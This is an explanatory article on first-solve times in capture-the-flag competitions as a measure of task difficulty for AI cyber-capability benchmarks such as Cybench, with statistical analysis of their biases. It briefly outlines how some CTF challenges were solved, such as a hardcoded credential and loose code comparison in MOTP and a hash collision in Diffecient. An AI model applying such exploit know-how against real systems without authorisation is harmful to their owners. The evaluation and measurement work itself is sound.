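# First-solve times in capture-the-flag competitions as a measure of security task difficulty

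## Capture-the-flag competitions, and why AI evaluations need human times

A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a security contest in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs, websites and files to retrieve secret strings of text called flags. A challenge's first-solve time is the time from its release, or from the start of the competition, until a team submits the first correct flag. Players call that first solve "first blood". Since 2024, some researchers who evaluate the hacking ability of AI systems have used challenges from past competitions as test tasks and rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Some also use the results to estimate how long a task an AI system can handle.

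### How a competition works

Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website, traces capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), named after the outdoor game, to the 1996 DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2020) describes them as an increasingly popular way for small teams to practise security skills outside formal courses. ENISA (2021), the EU's cybersecurity agency, drew on 879 public events for a statistical survey.

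Most capture-the-flag competitions use one of two formats. In attack-defence contests, each team runs its own servers and defends them while attacking the other teams' servers. In "jeopardy" contests, the only kind relevant here, the organisers write a list of separate challenges, each worth points, and teams attempt them in any order. A team that finds a flag pastes it into the competition website, which checks the string and updates a public scoreboard. Team members can split the list between them or all work on one hard problem, but the scoreboard shows only when the flag arrived.

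Competitions last from one day to several days. The 2022 HKCert competition in Hong Kong ran for exactly 48 hours over a weekend, according to pwn.college's archive page *HK Cyber Security New Generation CTF Challenge 2022*.

Most challenges fall into a few conventional categories. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 challenges from four competitions to make a benchmark for AI, and their selection gives a fair idea of the range:

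- 16 in cryptography, where the team recovers a message or key from a badly built cipher
- 8 in web security
- 6 in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code
- 4 in forensics, where the flag lies in hidden or deleted data inside files, memory dumps or recorded network traffic
- 2 in exploitation ("pwn" to players), where a bug in running software gives the attacker control of it
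- 4 miscellaneous ones

The four competitions drew between roughly 500 and 4,493 teams each.

Zhang and colleagues trust first-solve times partly because good teams have a reason to hurry. The first team to solve a challenge gets extra points or prizes, plus standing among other players. First-solve times on easy challenges can be very short. In *HKCERT 2024 Quals*, the player albertofdr reports being the first to solve a beginners' web challenge, in about two and a half minutes. The challenge ended with 587 solves.

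### An easy challenge, step by step

MOTP, short for "multiple one-time password", comes from the 2022 HKCert competition, whose organisers labelled it easy. Teams receive the source code of a small website and the address of a live copy. The site requires a username, a password and then three one-time codes like those a phone app generates.

The organisers planted two mistakes. They left a working username and password in the source code, where anyone who reads the right file will find them. The function that checks the one-time codes also compares values too loosely, so an input of the wrong type matches any code. A team that spots both mistakes can log in to the live site without a valid code, and the site then displays the flag. Teams need to log in to the live site because their copy of the files contains only a dummy flag.

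Submitting the exact string counts as solving the challenge. How the team got there makes no difference to the score.

The final login request is short, and someone who already knew the answer could write it in about a minute. Solvers spend their time finding out where to look. In *HKCERT CTF 2022 Write Up*, the entrant kynsonszetau describes first looking for a weakness in the mathematical function that generates the codes, then dropping the idea because this was not a cryptography challenge. A human time for a task like MOTP therefore largely measures search, including wrong turns, and a lucky or experienced first guess can make it much shorter.

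Such a challenge needs little change to become an AI task. Zhang and colleagues give the same files and the same live server to an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop with tools that let it issue commands and read the results. The agent scores 1 if it produces the flag and 0 if it doesn't. No human has to judge the quality of the work, which is a large part of the appeal. But the score is coarse. Yan points out in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that a model that found the weakness but could not build a working attack gets the same zero as a model that found nothing.

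### What a competition offers as a measure of difficulty

The best model in the first round of Cybench tests solved 7 of 40 tasks without hints, or 17.5%. That figure is almost impossible to interpret on its own, because seven tasks that any student could do in ten minutes would be a very different result from seven that take specialists a day. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) observe in *BRIDGE* that a benchmark score may rise because models improve on short, routine tasks while longer ones stay as far out of reach as before. A benchmark therefore needs to order its tasks from easy to hard, preferably by a measure that means something outside the benchmark.

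The easiest way to estimate difficulty is to count how many AI models fail each task. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues that this failure rate depends on which models attempted the task. A task that ten weak models fail may be easier than one that five strong models fail.

Competitions leave behind several records of how people got on, or how the organisers expected them to. Organisers attach labels such as "easy" and set points in advance. These exist for every challenge, but they are guesses, and each organiser guesses against a private idea of what is normal. MOTP's label is a decent example. siunam321, in *HKCERT CTF 2022 Writeups*, a player who finished 82nd of 309 teams, called that competition the hardest CTF they had ever played. "Easy" there may have meant easy compared with its neighbours on the list. (Some competitions let a challenge's points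 fall as more teams solve it, in which case the final points are really a solve count in disguise.)

The number of teams that solved a challenge is at least based on what players did. In the 2022 HKCert competition, 136 teams solved one cryptography challenge and only one team solved another, which was clearly harder. But the objection to failure rates applies here too, because the count depends on how many teams entered, how strong they were and how many opened the file. Help from the organisers can also inflate it. They published a beginners' guide with the full solution to albertofdr's two-minute challenge, and if teams had that guide during play, many of the 587 solves are weak evidence of how difficult the challenge was.

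Zhang and colleagues chose first-solve time as their measure of difficulty. They argue for it partly by criticising earlier work. InterCode-CTF took its tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and the NYU CTF Dataset took its tasks from CSAW, which students at New York University run. Both used points to measure difficulty. Zhang and colleagues call those points "subjectively determined", since the organisers set them before any competitor has seen the challenge. They call first-solve time objective because it comes from what competitors did.

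Their best example is Cell, which has the highest difficulty mark in the NYU dataset. They judged it comparable to RPGO, a reverse-engineering challenge from the Glacier competition that the first team solved in 45 minutes. In Cybench, 21 of the 40 tasks took longer than that, and the longest took 24 hours and 54 minutes. If the comparison is right, a challenge at the top of one organiser's scale would be near the middle of the Cybench tasks in difficulty, which could not be determined from its points.

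First-solve time is "objective" only in the narrow sense that somebody recorded it instead of judging it. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that it depends on the competition, both on which competitors took part and on how the time is calculated. If the field had been weaker, the recorded time for the same RPGO challenge would very probably have been longer.

### Human times and time horizons

First-solve time is one of several kinds of "human time" that evaluators attach to tasks. The main alternative is the individually timed baseline, which is how long one qualified person takes to finish the task alone under set conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation METR, gathered such baselines from skilled professionals, mostly for software work. Lyptus Research has since applied the method to offensive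 security with ten professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Other evaluators use estimates instead of timing people. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) assigns each task in its narrow cyber suite an estimate of how long an expert would need.

Kwa and colleagues used their baselines to define an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent's own speed doesn't affect its horizon, so an agent with a one-hour horizon might finish those tasks in four minutes or in three hours.

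The calculation borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for educational tests. These models start from a table of who got which item right and estimate two things from it, the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item. In its common logistic form the model is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-\beta))}$$

Here θ is the ability of the agent, β is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. When θ equals β, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. This chance approaches 1 as tasks get easier and 0 as they get harder.

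In ordinary item response theory, a task's difficulty, β, is estimated from the table of results. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fits a model of this kind to 250 tasks and places 66 of them above the ability of the strongest agent, which would be expected to solve each of those less than half the time. This method also accounts for differences in who attempted each task. But the scale has no units. It can be shifted or stretched without changing any prediction, so it cannot show whether those 66 tasks would take a person an hour or a month. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) adds that a β estimated this way can reflect things one might not want to call difficulty, such as a strict grader or a task the models already know.

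Kwa and colleagues keep the curve, but instead of estimating β from the agents' results, they replace it with the logarithm of human time. Each doubling of human time therefore counts as an equal step, whether from 5 minutes to 10 or from 5 hours to 10.

To illustrate how to find a horizon, suppose an agent tries five tasks ten times each, and let β be the base-2 logarithm of each task's human time in minutes.

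| Human time | β | Successes | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 1 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| 8 min | 3 | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 32 min | 5 | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 2 h 8 min | 7 | 1 of 10 | 8% |
| 8 h 32 min | 9 | 0 of 10 | 1% |

The curve that best fits these results has θ = 5 and a of about 1.2. It crosses 50% at β = 5, so the agent's 50% time horizon is 2^5 = 32 minutes. At the higher reliability of 80%, the same curve gives a horizon of about 14 minutes. Real data include many more tasks, and the results are less regular.

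Researchers can test whether log human time is a good substitute for β by estimating difficulty from agents' results in the usual way and comparing it with human time. Liu and colleagues did this on METR's tasks and found a good linear fit (R² of 0.81), with each unit of estimated difficulty corresponding to about 2.26 times the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found human time a strong predictor overall on a later set of 228 METR tasks, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. AISI also calls time horizons inexact predictors, since AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that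 people find hard.

Both statistical checks used METR's times, which come mainly from professionals working individually. Neither tested winning times from competitions between hundreds of teams, and there are reasons to expect those to give different results. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used Cybench's first-solve times as a reference point for time horizons. A reader objected that these times record the fastest team, not a typical expert. Peters agreed and thought this could be a significant reason why the paper's horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

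RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that novices and technical users, including some with a security background, found harder CTF challenges very difficult even with eight hours and an AI chatbot to help. Many such people would never finish RPGO, and the typical professional's time for it is unknown. The only recorded time is 45 minutes, set by the fastest of the 831 teams that Zhang and colleagues list for Glacier. That time alone doesn't show how hard the task is for a typical professional or a novice.

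## How a first-solve time is recorded

The 45 minutes for RPGO runs from the start of the Glacier competition to the automatic message on the competition's public Discord chat server that announced the first correct flag. Every first-solve time depends on two such timestamps. Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct both after the events from the information each organiser had left public, so they used a different procedure for almost every competition.

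| Competition | Tasks | Evidence of the first solve | Clock starts at | Shortest and longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox 2024 | 17 | Solve times of eight teams | Start of the event | 2 min; 6 h 8 min |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | Automatic Discord messages | Release of each challenge | 11 min; 24 h 54 min |
| Glacier 2023 | 9 | Automatic Discord messages | Start of the event | 5 min; 2 h 39 min |
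| HKCert 2022 | 2 | Manual Discord messages | Start for one task, second wave for the other | 32 min; 52 min |

### Automatic announcements and release waves

First-solve times are easy to determine for Glacier. An announcement on the server confirmed that all the challenges opened together, so all nine tasks share one start time. Software posted the first-solve messages, so any delay was probably only seconds, and Zhang and colleagues give the times to the second.

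SekaiCTF's times took more care to work out because its organisers released challenges in several batches, or release waves. Zhang and colleagues guess that this was meant to keep players in the competition. If a wave opens 12 hours into the event and a team solves one of its challenges an hour later, counting from the start of the event gives 13 hours instead of one. Missing a wave therefore always makes the times for its challenges too long, sometimes by a large factor. The SekaiCTF organisers had logged each release in the same Discord channel as the first solves, so Zhang and colleagues could subtract the right release time from each first solve's timestamp.

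Both timestamps come from the same channel, which helps prevent time-zone errors. pwn.college's *SekaiCTF 2023*, an archive page, gives the start of that competition as 16:00 UTC on 25 August 2023. *SekaiCTF 2023 Writeup*, by the player siunam321, gives it as midnight UTC on 26 August. The gap is exactly eight hours, which is Hong Kong's offset from UTC, so the second page probably mislabels Hong Kong time as UTC. Someone who took solve times from one source and the start from another could be wrong by eight hours, which is more than the longest first-solve time among Cybench's eight tasks from that event (under six hours).

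Even a perfect log doesn't show when the winning team opened the files, because the clock starts when the challenge opens. Peters notes that a team may work on several challenges in parallel or take them in sequence. A challenge that sits untouched for three hours and then takes someone twenty minutes has a first-solve time of 3 hours 20 minutes. The AI company Anthropic had the same problem in a HackTheBox contest between AI and human teams, when a researcher started its model Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic knew the length of the delay, so it could replot Claude's results as if it had started on time. Nobody can make that correction for the human teams behind Cybench's times, because the announcements show only when a flag arrived.

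### Eight teams out of thousands

The 17 HackTheBox tasks come from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, a five-day event that the training company Hack The Box held in March 2024. Its website did not list first-solve times, but it showed when each team had solved each challenge. Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every challenge, copied their timestamps by hand and subtracted the competition's start time. They used the shortest of the eight times for each challenge as its first-solve time.

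The real first solve may belong to a team outside that group. The paper's count of 4,493 teams comes from CTFtime, a site that ranks CTF teams. *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap* (panawesome, 2024) gives 5,730, and *Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse 2024*, by a solo entrant, forbytten, gives 5,694. The eight teams are fewer than one in 500 on any of these counts. A group of cryptography specialists who solved one challenge before anyone else and then stopped competing would not appear in the data. Adding more teams to the search can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so this method can make a time too long but never too short.

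It is hard to say how much too long these times are. The eight teams were presumably among the strongest in the field, and they may well include the true first solver on the hardest challenges. That is much less safe to assume on an easy challenge, where thousands of teams could have been racing from the first minute. Hack The Box may hold the real figures. Its *Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2021 event recap* lists a prize for the team with the "Most Bloods", which the company could hardly have awarded without tracking first solves.

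The method would not have worked for every competition. According to siunam321, the winning team at SekaiCTF 2023 solved 35 of 42 challenges, so a search for teams that had solved every challenge would very likely have found none.

The HackTheBox times also assume that all challenges opened at the start rather than in waves. Zhang and colleagues had an announcement confirming this for Glacier, but for HackTheBox they only found nothing to suggest waves. A challenge that a team solved two minutes after the start must have been open at the start, but longer times, such as 6 hours 8 minutes for the reverse-engineering task Flecks of Gold, can't be checked this way. If a challenge was released late, its true solve time was shorter than the recorded one.

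A smaller problem is rounding. The HackTheBox times are all in whole minutes, which makes no difference for Flecks of Gold. But the shortest time in Cybench, 2 minutes for Loot Stash, could be anything up to almost 3 minutes if the seconds were dropped. On the logarithmic scale used for time horizons, the difference could be more than half a doubling.

### Where MOTP's 52 minutes come from

The evidence is weakest for the two HKCert tasks, Back to the Past and MOTP, both from the November 2022 competition. The organisers released challenges in waves without saying which challenges each wave contained, and they announced solves by hand, on no fixed schedule.

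The event opened at 18:00 Hong Kong time, according to siunam321. At 18:32 the organisers announced that ten teams had solved Back to the Past, and Zhang and colleagues used 32 minutes as its first-solve time. Counting from the event's opening is correct here, because the second wave of challenges did not open until 22:00, so this one must have been available from the start. But the fastest team must have taken less than 32 minutes, possibly much less, because ten teams are unlikely to have finished in the same second.

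Zhang and colleagues mention that Back to the Past had a published solution, but don't say when it came out. HKCERT's press release *Hong Kong Cyber Security New Generation Capture the Flag Challenge 2022* (2022) describes "hand-in-hand" questions, which gave less experienced players step-by-step instructions. If Back to the Past was one of these, its 32-minute first-solve time reflects help that an AI agent attempting the task does not get.

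For MOTP, the announcement came at 22:52, 4 hours and 52 minutes into the event, and named four teams. The time then depends on when the challenge opened:

- If it opened with the second wave, the time is 4 h 52 min − 4 h = 52 minutes.
- If it opened at the start, the time is 4 h 52 min − 0 = 4 hours 52 minutes, or 292 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues chose 52 minutes because a new wave had opened shortly before the announcement and the organisers had put MOTP in the "easy" category. They are probably right. HKCERT counts 434 teams at the event, and it would be odd if none of them solved an easy web challenge for more than four hours and then several solved it within an hour of a new wave opening. However, this argument depends on the organisers' own difficulty label, and first-solve times were supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

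The second possible error, a late announcement, matters much more if the clock started late. The right-hand column below shows a hypothetical case in which the first team finished 15 minutes before the announcement.

| When MOTP opened | No delay | 15-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| With the second wave | 52 min | 37 min |
| At the start | 4 h 52 min | 4 h 37 min |

A 15-minute delay inflates the shorter time by about 40% and the longer one by about 5%. Choosing the wrong wave would change MOTP's time by a factor of 5.6. With the shorter time, MOTP is the 21st shortest of the 40 tasks. With the longer time it would be the 35th, between a challenge that took just over four hours and one that took five and a half.

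The choice also affects how impressive an AI result looks. The Cybench leaderboard lists the longest first-solve time among the tasks each model solved. In the first round of tests, GPT-4o's figure with hints was 52 minutes, for the task MOTP. Under the other reading of the same Discord message, it would be 4 hours 52 minutes.

A player's notes could settle whether MOTP was open from the start. For example, albertofdr mentions that one set of web challenges at HKCert's 2024 qualifier was. A similar remark about MOTP from someone who played in 2022 would be better evidence than its label.

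### How the 40 tasks were chosen

Zhang and colleagues first chose competitions by scoring them on how many of their challenges still worked, how easy the challenges were to run and how good the published solutions were. They then used first-solve time to choose tasks within those competitions, aiming for difficulty to rise fairly smoothly on a logarithmic scale. The chosen tasks have first-solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a 747-fold range.

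The even spread is therefore largely a product of selection, and it is no guide to how difficulty is distributed among CTF challenges in general. It is also only roughly even. Each band below covers a fourfold increase in time:

| First-solve time | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 min to under 8 min | 6 |
| 8 min to under 32 min | 7 |
| 32 min to under 2 h 8 min | 17 |
| 2 h 8 min to under 8 h 32 min | 9 |
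| 8 h 32 min to about 34 h | 1 |

The only task in the last band is Robust CBC, a cryptography challenge from SekaiCTF 2022 that took almost 25 hours. The next longest, Diffecient, took 7 hours 34 minutes. Without Robust CBC, the longest first-solve time would be 227 times the shortest.

Robust CBC may not have been the hardest challenge even at its own competition. Project SEKAI's *SekaiCTF 2022* (2022) lists ten teams as having solved it, while five other challenges had only one or two solves each. Zhang and colleagues used none of those five. They could not have used an unsolved challenge, because it would have no first-solve time.

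The length of an event also limits the first-solve times it can record. GlacierCTF's 2024 edition, held a year after the one in Cybench, lasted 24 hours, according to CTFtime, so a first-solve time of 24 hours 54 minutes would have been impossible. A challenge that took that long would have been recorded as unsolved.

### Why equal times need not mean equal difficulty

Permuted, from HackTheBox, and Network Tools, from SekaiCTF 2023, both have first-solve times of 42 minutes in Cybench. The Network Tools time is the first solve by any of 981 teams, counted from the release of the challenge. The Permuted time is the fastest among eight teams out of thousands, counted from the start of the event. If another team solved Permuted in 25 minutes, the Cybench data would not show it, and Permuted would look harder relative to Network Tools than it was.

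Better logs would fix that, but the competitions would still differ. HackTheBox allowed up to 20 players per team and set 67 challenges, so a full team had about three challenges per player and could open a good share of them in the first minute. HKCert limited teams to four, according to the HKCERT leaflet, and set 47 challenges over the weekend, or about twelve per player. A small team is more likely to leave a challenge unopened while it works on others, and that delay counts towards the challenge's first-solve time. The entrants also differed, as HKCert included a division for secondary schools, while a merger of existing teams won SekaiCTF 2023.

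Prizes can also affect which challenges players choose. At SekaiCTF 2025, the organisers paid prizes to the first three teams that solved each blockchain challenge. In *Sekai CTF 2025 blockchain*, the player thesavageteddy (2025) reports choosing those challenges because of the prizes and getting two of the four first solves. Such prizes probably shorten first-solve times in one category without making its challenges any easier.

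This is why Zhang and colleagues call GPT-4o's 52-minute result difficult to compare directly with results on tasks from other competitions. The warning applies to the whole scale, because the competitions are not spread evenly along it. Of the seven tasks with times above three hours, six come from SekaiCTF. Of the eleven with times of about 11 minutes or less, seven come from HackTheBox and only one from SekaiCTF. The hard end of Cybench would look harder than it is if SekaiCTF's players were slower to reach a given challenge than HackTheBox's, and easier if they were faster.

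Comparisons within one competition avoid most but not all of these problems. At SekaiCTF 2022, the first solve of Robust CBC took more than three times as long as the first solve of Diffecient, yet ten teams solved Robust CBC and seven solved Diffecient.

### Recovering times afterwards

Peters had hoped to collect many more first-solve times. The open-source software that runs many CTF competitions usually lets other programs read event logs and submission times, so a script could in principle gather them. But Peters found most old competition pages missing or inaccessible, and the existing CTF datasets' creators did not reply to requests.

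Archives of past competitions often keep the challenges but not the first-solve times. pwn.college hosts the SekaiCTF 2023 challenges for practice, but its scoreboard counts only solves made since it added them. CryptoHack, a training site for cryptography, logs its users' solves to the second in UTC, more precisely than some of Cybench's sources. But one of its entries records a user solving Diffecient on 30 May 2023, the year after the competition, so that timestamp cannot be a first-solve time. Zhang and colleagues say that the SekaiCTF times are also on the organisers' GitHub page, but the 2022 table there lists only author, difficulty label and number of solves. According to Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026), most research on AI hackers reported solve rates instead of times.

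Peters used five sets of tasks, and only Cybench had times from real competitors. Peters estimated the times for the other four. For the 150 tasks from InterCode-CTF and the NYU dataset, Peters made the estimates with an AI model's help, using Cybench tasks as reference points. Any error in the Cybench times could therefore carry over into those estimates.

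## What the fastest of many teams says about a task

Even with perfect timestamps, a first-solve time mixes the difficulty of a challenge with how many teams tried it, how good the best ones were and how soon they got round to it. For each team, the time from release to correct flag splits into a delay before anyone starts and the working time after that. The first-solve time (FST) is the smallest total:

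$$\text{FST} = \min_{\text{teams}}\,(\text{delay before starting} + \text{working time})$$

An invented example with three teams:

| Team | Delay | Working time | Flag arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 min | 70 min | 70 min |
| B | 60 min | 20 min | 80 min |
| C | 15 min | 50 min | 65 min |

The first-solve time is 65 minutes, set by team C, which neither started first nor worked fastest. Team B needed only 20 minutes, but its members were busy with something else for the first hour. Someone measuring how long the task takes people would want the whole "working time" column, but the first-solve time is only the smallest number in the last column.

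### The fastest of n

Leave delays aside for a moment and suppose that n teams all start at once. Suppose also that their working times are independent draws from one distribution, where F(t) is the chance that a given team finishes within time t. At time t a given team is still working with probability 1 − F(t). Nobody has the flag only if every team is still working, so

$$P(\min > t) = (1-F(t))^n$$

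Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, applied the same step to computers. They ran many copies of a randomised search program on separate processor cores and stopped as soon as one copy found an answer. Their predicted speed-ups matched real runs very well up to 100 cores and were about 20% off at 256 cores. How far hacking teams resemble processor cores is an open question.

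Setting the right-hand side to one half gives the median of the fastest time, which falls where F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n), or about 0.14% for 500 teams. A first-solve time from 500 equal teams is therefore roughly the time by which one team in 700 would finish. This is far out in the tail, so one can infer little from it about the middle of the distribution without also knowing how spread out the times are.

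To put numbers on this, assume that working times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a median m and a spread σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With σ = 1, about two thirds of teams finish within a factor of 2.7 of the median. With σ = 0.5, they finish within a factor of 1.65. The median fastest time is then

$$m \cdot e^{\sigma z_n}$$

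where z_n is about −1.5 for 10 teams, −3.0 for 500 and −3.6 for 5,000. The times below are an illustration and don't come from any competition.

| Median team | Spread σ | Teams | Median fastest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 1 | 10 | 27 min |
| 120 min | 1 | 500 | 6 min |
| 120 min | 1 | 5,000 | 3 min |
| 120 min | 0.5 | 500 | 27 min |
| 60 min | 0.5 | 500 | 13 min |

Once there are hundreds of teams, first-solve time depends only weakly on turnout. Going from 500 teams to 5,000 halves it, and the difference between Glacier's 831 teams and SekaiCTF 2023's 981 would change it by about 5%.

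Spread matters more. The tasks in the second and fourth rows take the median team equally long, yet one has a first-solve time more than four times the other's. The task in the last row takes the median team half as long as the task in the second row, but its first-solve time is twice as long, so ranking the two by first-solve time would put them in the wrong order.

A first-solve time is also a single observation. If many competitions each gave the σ = 1 challenge to 500 new teams, about nine in ten would record a first-solve time between 3 and 10 minutes. For two equally hard challenges of this kind, chance alone would make the first-solve times differ by a factor of two or more about one time in six.

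### Search and labour

Solve times probably vary much more on some challenges than on others. The web challenge MOTP consists almost entirely of searching for the right idea, so one player could finish very quickly while an equally good player spends an hour on a wrong one. Luck matters less in a challenge that requires several hundred lines of code, because everyone has to write them.

Truchet and colleagues also work through a distribution that captures this difference. It has a floor x₀ that no run can beat, plus a random search time, exponentially distributed, with an average of s. The expected fastest time among n runs is x₀ + s/n. Take two tasks that both average 120 minutes:

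- With a 10-minute floor and 110 minutes of search, the fastest of 500 teams needs 10 + 110/500, or about 10 minutes.
- With a 60-minute floor and 60 minutes of search, the fastest of 500 needs 60 + 60/500, or about 60 minutes.

With enough teams, first-solve time includes almost no searching, so it measures how long the task takes someone who goes more or less straight to the answer. That is useful to know, but it differs from the time people usually need.

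When a puzzle is badly posed and players have to guess what the author had in mind, almost everyone takes longer. But if hundreds of teams are guessing, one may guess right immediately, so the puzzle can have a long median solve time and a short first-solve time. Unintended solutions have a similar effect, because a single team that finds a shortcut sets the first-solve time. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that some teams solved the last challenge of an AI-hacking competition without using the feature that the challenge's stored data was meant to pass through.

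Their logs also give a rough idea of how much teams' times can vary. The competition ran for ten days in September 2025 and had 11 challenges. The median team captured its first flag 0.32 hours (about 19 minutes) after first launching a challenge, and the middle half of teams took between 0.16 and 1.21 hours. If those times were lognormal, σ would be about 1.5. This estimate is crude because the teams did not all solve the same challenge first, but it suggests that σ = 1 is not an extreme assumption.

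### Unequal teams and shared luck

The formula assumes that every team has the same distribution of solve times. If each team i instead has its own distribution F_i, the chance that nobody has finished by time t is the product of the terms 1 − F_i(t). A team with no realistic chance of solving the task contributes a factor of almost exactly 1, so ten thousand such teams could enter with almost no effect on the first-solve time.

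Many teams enter a competition and solve nothing. *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this was true of about 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF, one of the hardest competitions. In the competition that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 504 registered, 217 solved at least one challenge, 170 launched the last challenge and 74 solved it. The correct n for the formula therefore differs for each challenge and shrinks as challenges get harder.

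This exaggerates the distance between easy and hard challenges. Suppose 500 teams can solve an easy challenge and only 10 can solve a hard one, with σ = 1 in both cases. The first-solve time will be about a twentieth of the median among capable teams for the easy challenge, and more than a fifth for the hard one. The ratio of the hard challenge's first-solve time to the easy one's will therefore be about four and a half times the ratio of their medians.

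For its HackTheBox tasks, Cybench used the fastest time among eight teams, so n is 8. With eight teams, the median fastest time on the 120-minute task with σ = 1 would be 30 minutes instead of 6. But these eight teams were far better than average, so their median time would be well under 120 minutes. Having fewer teams raises the fastest time and having better teams lowers it, and nobody knows by how much.

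The formula also assumes that each team's luck is independent of the others'. But a misleading task description or a server crash slows every team, even in a field of 500. To the extent that luck is shared, a large field shortens the first-solve time by less than the formula predicts.

First-solve times within one competition are also not independent, because while a strong team is working on one challenge, it is not competing to solve another first.

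### Clock time and person-hours

Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge, one of the HackTheBox tasks, has a first-solve time of exactly two hours in Cybench. Any of the following would produce that number:

| What the fastest team did | Clock time | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the challenge for 90 minutes, then one member solved it in 30 | 2 h | 0.5 |
| One member worked on it throughout | 2 h | 2 |
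| Four members worked on it throughout | 2 h | 8 |

The amount of human work varies sixteenfold across these cases. An individually timed baseline, like those METR collected from professionals, avoids this ambiguity because one person does all the work.

Team sizes vary widely, as ENISA found across the competitions it analysed. The US government's President's Cup requires teams of two to five people, according to CISA's *President's Cup 6 Key Information*. Hack The Box's *Business CTF 2024 FAQ* allows one to 30. In *Poster*, Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) draw on 20 years with ENOFLAG, a university team in Berlin. They say on-site competitions can limit teams to 5 to 10 people, but online competitions cannot really enforce a limit, and some teams bring 50 or more. ENOFLAG itself has often played with over 40 people, many of them beginners.

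Even when a team's size is known, there is little indication of who worked on what, so multiplying the clock time by the number of members would clearly be wrong. The HackTheBox event in Cybench allowed 20 players per team, but by forbytten's figures it had 12,965 players in 5,694 teams, or about 2.3 each. The teams that set the first-solve times may have been close to the limit. siunam321 played for the winning team at SekaiCTF 2023 but lists 0 individual solves.

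*Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) has the best description of how strong teams divide their work. It draws on focus groups with the top five teams of picoCTF 2019, a two-week competition in which 18,201 teams scored. All five teams relied on specialists. Each member usually took charge of a category, such as web security or reverse engineering, mainly so that two people wouldn't work on the same problem without knowing it. A specialist who got stuck first asked a teammate with some skill in that category, then the rest of the team. One team had no real specialist in reverse engineering, so its members did those challenges together.

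If top teams generally play like this, the first-solve time of an easy challenge is close to one specialist's working time, while a hard challenge more often takes several people. Clock time would then understate the total work most for hard challenges. The smaller number of teams capable of solving hard challenges has the opposite effect, because it lengthens their first-solve times.

A team's speed advantage over one person depends on how its members work. If four members attack the 120-minute challenge (σ = 1) independently and stop when one succeeds, the same formula applies with n = 4. The median time falls to about 44 minutes, or almost three person-hours of work in total. The team could be faster if members share what they find, or slower if they get in each other's way.

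There is little evidence on real teams. Cuevas and colleagues heard from 17 of the 25 members of five teams, who described their own play from memory. Only American school students could win prizes in that competition. The top teams in Cybench's competitions probably specialised, but nobody has published how many people worked on each first solve or for how long.

### Specialists, familiar tricks and prizes

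A specialist who has seen a trick before may not need to search for it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the fast human teams in a contest against AI attributed their speed to long experience and familiarity with standard techniques.

Peters describes a Cybench task with a first-solve time of about seven and a half hours, which can only be Diffecient, a cryptography challenge from SekaiCTF 2022. The service in this challenge stores keys and uses a Bloom filter to check whether a key is already stored. A Bloom filter is a compact record that marks several positions for each item added. The attacker adds one key that marks the same 47 positions as a second key, which fits a required text pattern. The service then treats the second key as already stored and grants administrator access.

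The two keys come from a published pair of inputs that collide under the hash function the service uses. A player who already knew about that pair could have skipped much of the work, while others had to find the publication or derive a collision from scratch. The first-solve time of 7 hours 34 minutes therefore depends a good deal on what a handful of people had read by October 2022.

Players learn such tricks from write-ups, the solutions that teams publish after a competition. A trick that took hours the first time may take minutes once the write-up is out, so a first-solve time depends on the year of the competition as well as on the teams that entered. Schneider and colleagues report that teams now publish fewer write-ups and share more of them in closed groups such as private Discord servers. That probably gives well-connected teams a larger advantage on familiar techniques. Prepared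 scripts should have a similar effect. Write-ups and scripts both help most on standard kinds of challenge and least on original ones.

Rewards for speed vary more than Zhang and colleagues' general description suggests. In January 2023 the organisers of idekCTF offered $300 in a digital currency for the first solve of each blockchain challenge, $250 for the second and $100 for the third, according to CTFtime. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* describes a 2026 competition that rewards early solves and recognises first solves. But rCTF, a program for running competitions, deliberately has no such bonus. Its developers argue in *Things we will not implement* that extra points for the first solve reward a team's time zone, size and availability at the opening minute as well as its skill.

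That objection to a scoring rule applies just as well to first-solve time as a measure of difficulty. If those three things are unfair to reward because they aren't skill, they are also a poor basis for a difficulty rating.

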